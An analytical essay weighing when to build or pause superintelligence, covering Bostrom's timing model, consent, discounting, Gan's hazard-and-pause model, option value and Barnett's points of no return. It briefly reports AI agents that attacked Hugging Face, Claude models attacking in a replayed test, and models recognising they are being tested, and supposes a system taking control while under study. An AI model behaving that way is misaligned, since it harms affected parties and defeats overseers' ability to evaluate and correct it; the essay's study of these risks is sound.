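A heart patient can refuse surgery, but launching advanced AI would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which he doubts they would give. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Both his expectation and the assumption that people want what Bostrom's model maximises are guesses.

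In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers a similar objection by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He adds that the real decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process. Both points are fair, but they leave open who decides when there are eight billion patients. A halt also affects people who never agreed to it, such as someone with two years to live. But governments can lift a halt, which may be a reason to require more consent for a launch than for a halt.

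Another critic objected that the model's calculation depends only on the expected share of people who die, which a footnote in the paper confirms. It therefore gives the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to deliberately killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the 3 percent who survive the second could rebuild.

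Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers match. He also noted that people who care about equality might object to such different fates. Those replies explain why the second deal is so repellent, but they don't make the first attractive. Jones admits that his own models have the same weakness, because a 10 percent chance of extinction counts the same in them as the certain death of a tenth of the population. He writes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the tolerable risk.

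The broadest complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. One participant in the discussion called the result "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. By the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a small chance of immortality. Besides, many living people want their descendants, or humanity, to carry on.

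Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", where moral views share a decision in proportion to their plausibility, and thinks it useful to know how that member would vote. He also argues that governments act more like servants of their current citizens than neutral guardians of everyone who might ever live. That seems true of how they budget, but a government that cares less about future people is still far from indifferent to extinction.

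### Who gains from haste

The best time to launch superintelligence differs even among people alive today. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want it sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. If each person's death rate stays constant, someone expected to live 5 more years has a 14 percent chance of surviving a ten-year delay, compared with 85 percent for someone expected to live 60 more years.

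How far they disagree about a launch now depends on how much life they could gain. If a launch offers 1,400 years, the thresholds are 99.6 percent for the first person and 95.7 percent for the second, so they hardly disagree. If it adds only 20 years to each life, the thresholds are 80 percent and 25 percent. Old and young therefore disagree most when the medical gains are modest, which is also the less speculative case.

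The growth model also implies that people with higher incomes should accept less risk. With γ at 2, growth at 10 percent a year and risk at 1 percent a year, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent. Someone with twice the average would never want to run it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries might therefore tolerate more risk than the United States. He also warns that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Those entrepreneurs are mostly rich, which in this model should make them more cautious, so a greater willingness to gamble would have to come from something other than income.

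Many people think public policy should give extra weight to the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. In an invented example, old people have 5 years left, an equal number of young people have 60, and a launch would add 20 years to each life but carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. The old would gain 0.5 × 25 − 5, or 7.5 years each on average, and the young would lose 60 − 0.5 × 80, or 20 years each. The launch is a bad idea if everyone's years count equally, but a good one if each year counts more than about 2.7 times as much for the old.

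This assumes that the old are the worse-off group, which is true if we count the years they have left. But a 20-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had a much shorter life than an 85-year-old. If what matters most is reaching about 70, a view Bostrom calls the "full cup", the young need protecting and the best launch date moves much later. He rejects this view, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whose claim is stronger when the young have to share the risk.

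For poor people, the argument also depends on access to life-extending treatment. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, which strengthens their interest in haste. But they would probably be the last to receive an expensive treatment. If it never reached them, they would bear the full risk of a launch and gain no extra years, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would count against launching.

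Family ties also affect when people want a launch. An old person may prefer a later one for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out, since the young also want to save their parents and grandparents, which favors an earlier launch. That balance includes only people already alive and leaves out those not yet born.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom became well known for the opposite emphasis. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* took an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, and argued that very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. He estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of that by one percentage point adds 10 million years in expectation, while a delay loses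 only the years it lasts.

In a post on an internet forum, a supporter of the PauseAI movement used this kind of reasoning to compare building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100. The calculation assumes a 50 percent chance of success in 2034 and 70 percent in 2100, because waiting allows more time for safety research. Success is worth $10<sup>26</sup>, failure costs $10<sup>18</sup>, and the delay costs $10<sup>24</sup> in deaths and suffering. Building early then has an expected value of about $5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and waiting about $7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. On these figures, waiting would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only from 50 to 51 percent.

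The figures are guesses, but they favour the opposing side. About 4 billion people would die between 2034 and 2100 at today's rate. At $10 million per life, the value Jones uses in his spending model, that comes to $4 × 10<sup>16</sup>, a tiny fraction of the cost the calculation allows for. A commenter on the post objected that civilisation might collapse for other reasons while it waited, which is a better objection than disputing how much value to assign to the future.

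The same probabilities lead to the opposite conclusion on a person-affecting view. With a 50 percent chance of success, launching now gives each living person an expected 700 years of life. At Bostrom's constant death rate, only 19 percent of them would survive a 66-year delay. The delay would therefore cut their life expectancy to about 220 years, including the years spent waiting, even though it makes the launch safer. Even if the delay made the launch perfectly safe, they could expect only about 300 years, so no amount of safety research could make a 66-year pause worthwhile for people who care only about their own lifespans.

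This is probably the deepest disagreement between supporters of a long halt and supporters of rapid development, and better forecasts would not resolve it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be right for humanity as a whole. A company's leaders could therefore share the public's estimate of the danger and still want to launch too early.

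Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the future almost full weight, the tolerable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also doubles lifespans, the tolerable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is partly because the birth rate in the model never changes, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example without that growth, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results assume that AI comes now or never. If it could come a few decades later and more safely, future generations would get their long lives anyway, and the case for hurrying on their behalf would mostly disappear.

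### Discounting and doubt

Discounting weakens both extreme conclusions. It lowers Bostrom's 97 percent to 44 percent, and it weakens the argument about millions of years even more. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent justifies a delay of about two years. The PauseAI calculation reverses at a discount rate of roughly half a percent.

Caring less about people merely because they will be born later is hard to defend, and many philosophers reject it. But a yearly chance that nuclear war or a pandemic ends civilisation also reduces the weight of future lives in the calculation, because those lives may never happen. If waiting exposed the world to a half-percent yearly risk of extinction that a successful superintelligence would remove, a 66-year pause would roughly break even using the forum's probabilities. The case for a very long halt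 therefore depends on the world being fairly safe during the halt.

Doubt about whether the far future will be good matters much more than doubt about its size, since even a thousandth of $10<sup>26</sup> is far more than the lives lost to delay are worth at $10 million each. If the far future is as likely to be terrible as wonderful, preserving it has an expected value of about zero, and only people alive today (and perhaps their children) are left in the calculation. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends giving priority to the far future, has sections on this kind of cluelessness and on fanaticism. The same doubt applies to the very long lives that Bostrom considers. If people count only the next hundred years of their own lives, because nobody can tell what the later centuries would be like, his threshold falls from 97 to 60 percent.

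A government that is unsure which view is right could multiply each view's stakes by its plausibility. The view that counts everyone would then nearly always win, even at a plausibility of 1 percent, because its stakes are so much larger. In a moral parliament, where each view gets votes in proportion to its plausibility, it would get only 1 percent of the votes. The parliament seems better, because multiplying lets the view with the largest stakes win even if it is implausible.

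Both views could justify some of the same delays. At Bostrom's death rate, about 5 percent of people alive today would die during a two-year delay. On his undiscounted count, the delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it raises the chance of success from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. Someone who counts future generations would accept the same delay for a far smaller improvement.

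## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Whether a delay is worth the lives lost because of it depends on safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this, but researchers can still use formal models to work out how high it would have to be for a delay to be worthwhile, and at what stage of development a delay would do the most good.

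### How long to wait

The simplest timing model has one decision, when to launch superintelligence. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but also exposes people to other risks that might kill them first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster, in proportion, than those other risks accumulate. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, as Bostrom notes in summarising earlier work. In all of these models, catastrophe again means only extinction.

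Bostrom's own version uses the lifespans from his comparison of launching now with never launching, 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The yearly death rates are therefore *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after it. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a continuous yearly rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A launch at time *t* gives each person an expected

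(1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

years of life. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds. The total is highest at

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

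If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Rate at which research cuts the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | 50% | 700 |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 19% | About 900 |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 5% | About 1,190 |

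In Bostrom's tables, a rate of 10 percent a year means that exactly a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. On that definition, the delays are 9.4 and 3.9 years rather than 9.5 and 4.8.

In this model, slow and fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch than moderate progress does. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success only from 50 to 50.5 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, it is below 5 percent within five years, and another year would remove less than two percentage points. The longest justified delay is 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year. That maximum is about nine months if the starting risk is 5 percent, and 20 years if it is 80 percent.

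The results are much less stable than a formula makes them look. The next table keeps the starting risk at 50 percent and changes what counts:

| What counts | Best delay at 1% a year | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people alive today | None | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 29 years | 11.6 years | 4.9 years |
| The same, and life after a launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.9 years |
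| Only humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 170 years | 39 years | 11 years |

If safety research is slow, a modest discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and assuming a better life afterwards changes it back to launching immediately. The bottom row, where individual deaths don't count, also removes most of the argument that slow progress is a reason to launch sooner. Waiting loses little in that case, and slow progress is a reason to wait longer unless it falls below about 0.1 percent a year.

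### Pausing once the dangerous system exists

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, although assuming a constant rate simplifies the mathematics. Bostrom argues that until a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers can only study weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with their work. He expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the earlier pace, and finally a long period of little improvement.

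Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 40 percent on the day the system is ready. Research then cuts it at a continuous yearly rate of 200 percent for three months, 70 percent for the next year and 10 percent after that. The risk falls to 24 percent after three months and 12 percent after 15 months. Progress is then too slow to justify the deaths that would occur during further delay, so the best pause is 15 months. If research had cut the risk at 10 percent a year throughout, the best pause would have been about seven years, and the risk at launch would still have been 19 percent.

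In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the dangerous capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In many scenarios he finds it best to speed up the earlier work, because a month spent there improves safety less than a month at the end. In one example, the system would arrive in five years by default, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

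The AI Futures Project also prefers to slow down late. But it says that more time at lower capability levels may be better if a company can't stop rivals from stealing or copying its models, because there is less to steal at those levels.

A bigger problem is that Bostrom's model assumes the finished system itself poses no danger while it is in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. A system that could take control of the world might do so while researchers were studying it, and the pause would then begin too late.

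The best length for a pause also depends on the state of the world. It would be shorter if near-superintelligent systems made bioweapons or war more likely, as they might, and longer if medicine improved. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline slows by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would today.

### Letting tests decide the date

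A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers will learn how dangerous the system is as they work. Bostrom therefore adds tests to the model. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails equals its actual risk at that moment.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Under these rules, a pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. After a second test, the estimate is 13 percent if the system has passed both and 56 percent if it has failed both. Without tests, the estimate would be 32 percent in every case, so someone who planned a fixed pause would have to treat a probably safe system the same way as a probably lethal one.

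When systems can be tested, the best plan is to launch a system early, usually within a year or two, if it keeps passing, and to wait if it keeps failing. The model's tests are deliberately crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they still improve the expected outcome. Bostrom adds that their value depends on whether the people in charge would hold back a system that failed. It also depends on whether a system behaves the same way in tests as outside them, which his model assumes.

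### What a year's delay could achieve

Gan's November 2026 model includes the danger of having a powerful system around, even during a pause. In it, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The model covers the transition the AI Futures Project describes from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts.

Danger comes from two sources. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, and it builds up with every month that passes. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. The monthly hazard is

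(*h* + *k* × pace) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge lowers both hazards in the same proportion, and each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves them. A slowdown therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it lowers the total only if researchers learn enough in the extra months.

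A regulator in the model promises to cap the monthly hazard at about 0.049 for three companies together, or 1.6 percent for each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. The regulator has to choose the rules before knowing how productive safety research is.

The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and include the 18-month transition, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the 40 percent risk under a cap. Gan assumes that the 40 percent risk is the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to calculate how productive safety research would have to be. On this assumption, a month of research with 5 percent of the lab's compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

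The lowest productivity at which anyone could keep both promises follows in three steps:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers must halve it 5.8 times.
2. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17.2 months. (Twenty times the usual compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.)
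3. The lab has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay. Since 17.2/30 is 0.57, the promises are incompatible if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

No rule can get around this limit. Even 0.57 is generous, because it leaves no compute for building the final model.

Gan also describes a plan that works at 0.69 times the assumed productivity. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and builds nothing stronger, while its compute quadruples. The lab can then follow the original 18-month development path using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the other seven-eighths into safety.

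At 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit because the 75 percent assumes the full productivity, at which the plan would leave only a 2 percent risk. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. A regulator who could rule out anything below the assumed productivity could use a milder plan with 7.5 months of initial learning. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of that value, and the risk would be 8 percent.

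If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work. That range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about productivity. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that a risk cap would leave a 50 percent risk instead of 40 percent, the same calculation would give a productivity about 30 percent lower, enough to bring it from the assumed value down to roughly 0.69.

The thresholds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 percent, provided the ceiling is lowered in proportion. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but under the plan that works at the higher threshold, customers lose 43 percent of their services over five years.

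The ceiling alone provides little protection. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would produce a 77 percent total risk. The plan's risk is only 8 percent because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time and reaches it only at the end. If research is weak, a ceiling can increase the total risk. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, a lab that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling falls 52 months behind. When Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, this slowdown adds 20 percentage points to the total risk because the lower hazard lasts so much longer.

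Gan's assumption that 8.3 percent of the hazard can be removed each month is optimistic by the standards of the simple timing model. It amounts to a continuous rate of about 103 percent a year, twice the fastest rate in the tables above. At that rate, and with a starting risk of 75 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of a little over three years. The comparison is rough because the two models define the risk differently, but it suggests that even people who care only about their own lifespans could want much more time than a 12-month lead allows.

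### When a late pause is better

Bostrom's case for a late pause survives in Gan's model only under fairly narrow conditions. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research and then repeats the remaining development path. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every row:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
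|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting the pause later makes a noticeable difference only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. The best time to pause is still fairly early in terms of capability. Most of the capability gains come near the end, so by month 9.2 the lab has covered only about 18 percent of the distance to the final model. After month 16.7 in the basic scenario, pausing becomes more dangerous than continuing, even if all the capability compute goes to safety.

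The ceiling can force a lab to pause later than this. With the assumptions in the bottom row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the lab can keep both promises only if it starts the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. Knowledge from an earlier pause would fade too much before the strongest models arrived, and by month 15.8 the lab would be about to exceed the ceiling. At the original ceiling of 0.049, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

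Bostrom and Gan could both be right about their own cases, because they make different assumptions about how much a windfall would raise research productivity and how safe it would be to keep the system in a laboratory. A windfall that made research ten or twenty times as productive would favour a later pause far more than a threefold improvement would, as long as keeping the system in a laboratory was fairly safe. Evidence could inform both assumptions.

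### The argument that faster progress is safer

If nobody learned anything from safety research, going slower would usually increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer at every dangerous level.

In the basic model of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. Suppose (with invented figures) that the world must pass through a stage with a 1 percent yearly hazard. The risk is 18 percent if this takes 20 years and 9.5 percent if it takes 10.

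Stopping forever would make a catastrophe certain in this model, because a hazard above zero that never falls eventually produces one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 state. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the hazard never falls as technology advances, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster does no harm. If it does eventually fall, going faster gets the world to safety sooner.

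Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard might rise at first and then decline, as some kinds of pollution have. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

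This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it is much less relevant to slowing AI for a year or two. The result applies when all technology accelerates at once, not when AI capabilities speed up while alignment research, lawmaking and everything else continue at their old pace.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. In it, dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, while safety measures that improve with time divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>. If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

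Gan's basic scenario resembles this counterexample because safety knowledge grows with each month of research, at a rate that does not depend on how capable the models are. If better safety research required better models, the original argument would be stronger. The dispute about speed therefore depends on what makes safety research productive.

If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed can be dangerous in itself, and Gan notes that faster progress adds risk if doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard at any given time. This is the worry about a compute overhang, in which chips accumulate during a pause and development then moves very quickly.

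Without that effect, a pause can help even if nobody learns anything. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab would resume with more compute and move through the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

The argument about wealth depends on sensible policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or speed directly adds to the danger. Someone who thinks both are true of the AI race could accept their model and still want to slow down.

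### Evidence on safety productivity

There is little direct evidence on how productive safety research is. Amodei thinks safety researchers get much more done with today's models than they could with the weaker ones of 2023. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on.

AI that does research might raise productivity further. METR believed that AI help explained much of the doubling in Anthropic's speed on well-specified tasks. Safety research may gain less, because an AI needs a score to improve if it is to try hundreds of methods and keep the best, and nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would stay under control. If people still have to choose the projects, more compute will help less than more time for people to think, which favours delay.

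Since nobody knows the productivity, it matters which rules would still work if it turned out to be low. Gan adjusts each rule so that it uses a year's delay, keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, and calculates how many percentage points the rule takes off that risk:

| Rule | Research a quarter as productive as assumed | Half as productive | As assumed | One and a half times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
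| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research | 15.3 | 34.7 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | 20.8 | 35.0 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 6.4 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | Adds 24.5 | Adds 20.8 | 10.5 | 60.1 |

Rules that move compute into safety research early help across this whole range, while a ceiling does harm if research is weak. If research were almost useless, at a hundredth of the assumed productivity, even the minimum shares would raise the risk to about 80 percent. All these figures come from the model, so they are not evidence of how productive safety research really is.

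Safety tests may not be reliable enough to measure whether extra time makes AI safer. The newer Claude models that attacked less often in the UK AI Security Institute's replayed scenario also said more often that they were being tested. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that systems in Bostrom's testing model recognise the tests and pass half of those they would otherwise have failed. After one pass, the true average risk would be 34 percent, but an assessor who trusts the test would put it at 24 percent. A rule that launches systems when they pass would then launch some too early. The same problem affects Gan's ceiling, since a regulator can't enforce a limit on a hazard that nobody can measure.

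### What would have to be measured

Gan concludes that the two most important measurements are how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the resulting knowledge carries over to stronger models. At the scenario's assumed productivity, a lab that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety halves the hazard of later models about every 8 months. At the scenario's thresholds of 0.69 and 0.57 times that productivity, halving the hazard takes just under 12 months and about 14 months, respectively.

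If a year of ordinary safety research halves the danger of the next models, a regulator could just about promise both a low monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. If halving the danger takes much longer than 14 months, the regulator would have to accept more risk, find more time or improve the research.

Researchers could test whether an extra year makes AI safer by applying year-old safety methods to one version of a new model and the newest methods to another, then comparing their rates of serious failures. They would also need to record the staff and compute that went into the year's work. The hardest requirement to meet at present is testing the models in situations they cannot tell apart from real use.

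Even a good experiment would measure only failures that people can observe and survive. It would settle the question of timing only if methods that prevent those failures also prevent a takeover, and the two camps of experts would disagree about whether they do. A poor result would be easier to interpret, because methods that can't halve ordinary failures in a year are unlikely to do better against a system that is trying to defeat them.

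The experiment would also have to cover several generations of models. If half of all safety knowledge becomes useless by the time the strongest models are built, Gan's plan requires a halving about every seven and a half months, which is faster than the assumed productivity allows. A lab that has kept its older models and a record of its methods could start testing for this loss now.

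## Whether to act now or wait for more evidence

Measuring how productive safety research is could take years, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Waiting for more evidence could mean that developers hold off on building stronger models until somebody shows that the models are safe, or that governments hold off on limiting AI until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Which kind of waiting makes sense depends largely on whether people could undo a mistake.

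### Why a good bet can be worth postponing

Economists first studied this question in decisions about developing wild land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately, asked when to develop land irreversibly. They found that calculations that ignore what people may learn later favour development too much, because they leave out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

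Suppose, using invented figures, that damming a valley earns 10 in the first period and is equally likely to earn another 50 or lose 40 in the second. Building the dam now has an expected value of 10 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 15, so it is better than never building. But if people will know by the second period which outcome to expect, they can wait and build only if the dam would earn 50. Waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 = 25, so it is better than building now.

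Waiting gives up 10 in early benefits and avoids an expected loss of 20. With these payoffs, building now is better than never building if the chance of damage is below two-thirds, and waiting is better than building now if that chance is above a quarter.

The OECD notes that the argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If there is no opportunity to learn, people who wait have to build in the second period without new evidence, which is worth only 5, so building now is better. If the evidence may not arrive in time, waiting is better only when the chance that it will is above 50 percent.

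Anyone who supports a pause for its option value must expect people to learn something during it. Irving thinks the answers to the most important questions will come too late. That is a good reason not to demand proof of danger before limiting AI, but it also makes it harder to argue that a pause would produce those answers.

### What people could not undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) looks at 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett starts from the training limits and chip inspections in the draft halt agreement, which he co-wrote, and asks what would make them unworkable.

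| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can copy itself and survive without human help |
| Difficult | Chips spreading until nobody can trace them; chip production spreading to more places; methods for training across many small sites; restrictions on research failing; society coming to depend on AI; geopolitical changes, including a war between the US and China |
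| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The items in the top row are mostly knowledge and software, which people can copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, so even a company that had deleted a model could not prove it to a rival government.

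Better algorithms are just as hard to undo. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs the draft agreement's maximum compute today would fall below the monitoring threshold in less than 14 months at the fastest rate, or about four years at the slowest.

Most AI computing power sits in a few large data centres, which inspectors could find easily, but a small share of untraced chips could still be enough for a dangerous training run.

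### Acting before the danger is visible

Barnett argues that governments can't rely on waiting until AI gets close to one of these points of no return, because nobody can tell when one is near. Nobody knows how many untraced chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, but admits there might be more time.

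OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how little tests may reveal even about a finished model. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that, about half the time, the model detected that it was being tested. OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company that they could not say whether it was safe.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before the signals are clear, but the measures he recommends are much milder than a halt:

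- Find existing AI chips, fight smuggling, and require new chips to report their location in order to work. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power remotely.
- Keep chip production concentrated by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
- Develop monitors that can tell training from running a finished model and can withstand an attack by a government.
- Make companies report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also work permanently at the companies, as they do at nuclear plants.
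- Exchange information with China about the location of data centres and the progress of AI inside companies.

Under these measures, a university that wants its own chips might have to rent them instead, and foreign customers may dislike hardware that reports its location to the US government. These drawbacks are small compared with those of a halt, and most of the measures would also be useful for pacing.

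However, none of the five stops a company from training a catastrophically dangerous model, a step Barnett himself considers almost impossible to reverse. His definition of such models includes any that could substantially help to build a harmful successor. METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI help, so the best current models may be close to meeting that definition. If one already does, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models.

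### A pause may be hard to reverse too

The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, and a pause that never ended could have a very large irreversible cost. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum essay, contrasts moratoriums that soon ended with bans that may never end. The first group includes the pause on recombinant DNA experiments that scientists accepted voluntarily in 1974, the pause on gain-of-function work that began in 2014, and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening. The second includes the laws against human cloning and editing inheritable genes.

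In the dam example, waiting is worth 25 if people are free to build later. Waiting is still better than building now as long as the chance of the delay becoming a permanent ban is below 40 percent. If the evidence is also only 75 percent likely to arrive in time, that limit falls to 25 percent.

Five moratoriums are too few to estimate a probability reliably. Many people also object to cloning and gene editing on principle, and no industry the size of AI was pushing to resume them. AI companies would lobby hard to end a pause, but voters who supported it to protect their jobs might want to keep it.

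*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post by the pseudonymous wolajacy (30 November 2026), makes a bolder version of the argument. It says that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance anyone will get to build it. In this account, only two basic forces drive AI: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, and growing investment. The post argues that because investment depends on momentum, a pause would probably scare investors away for a long time, leaving only the slow improvement in chips.

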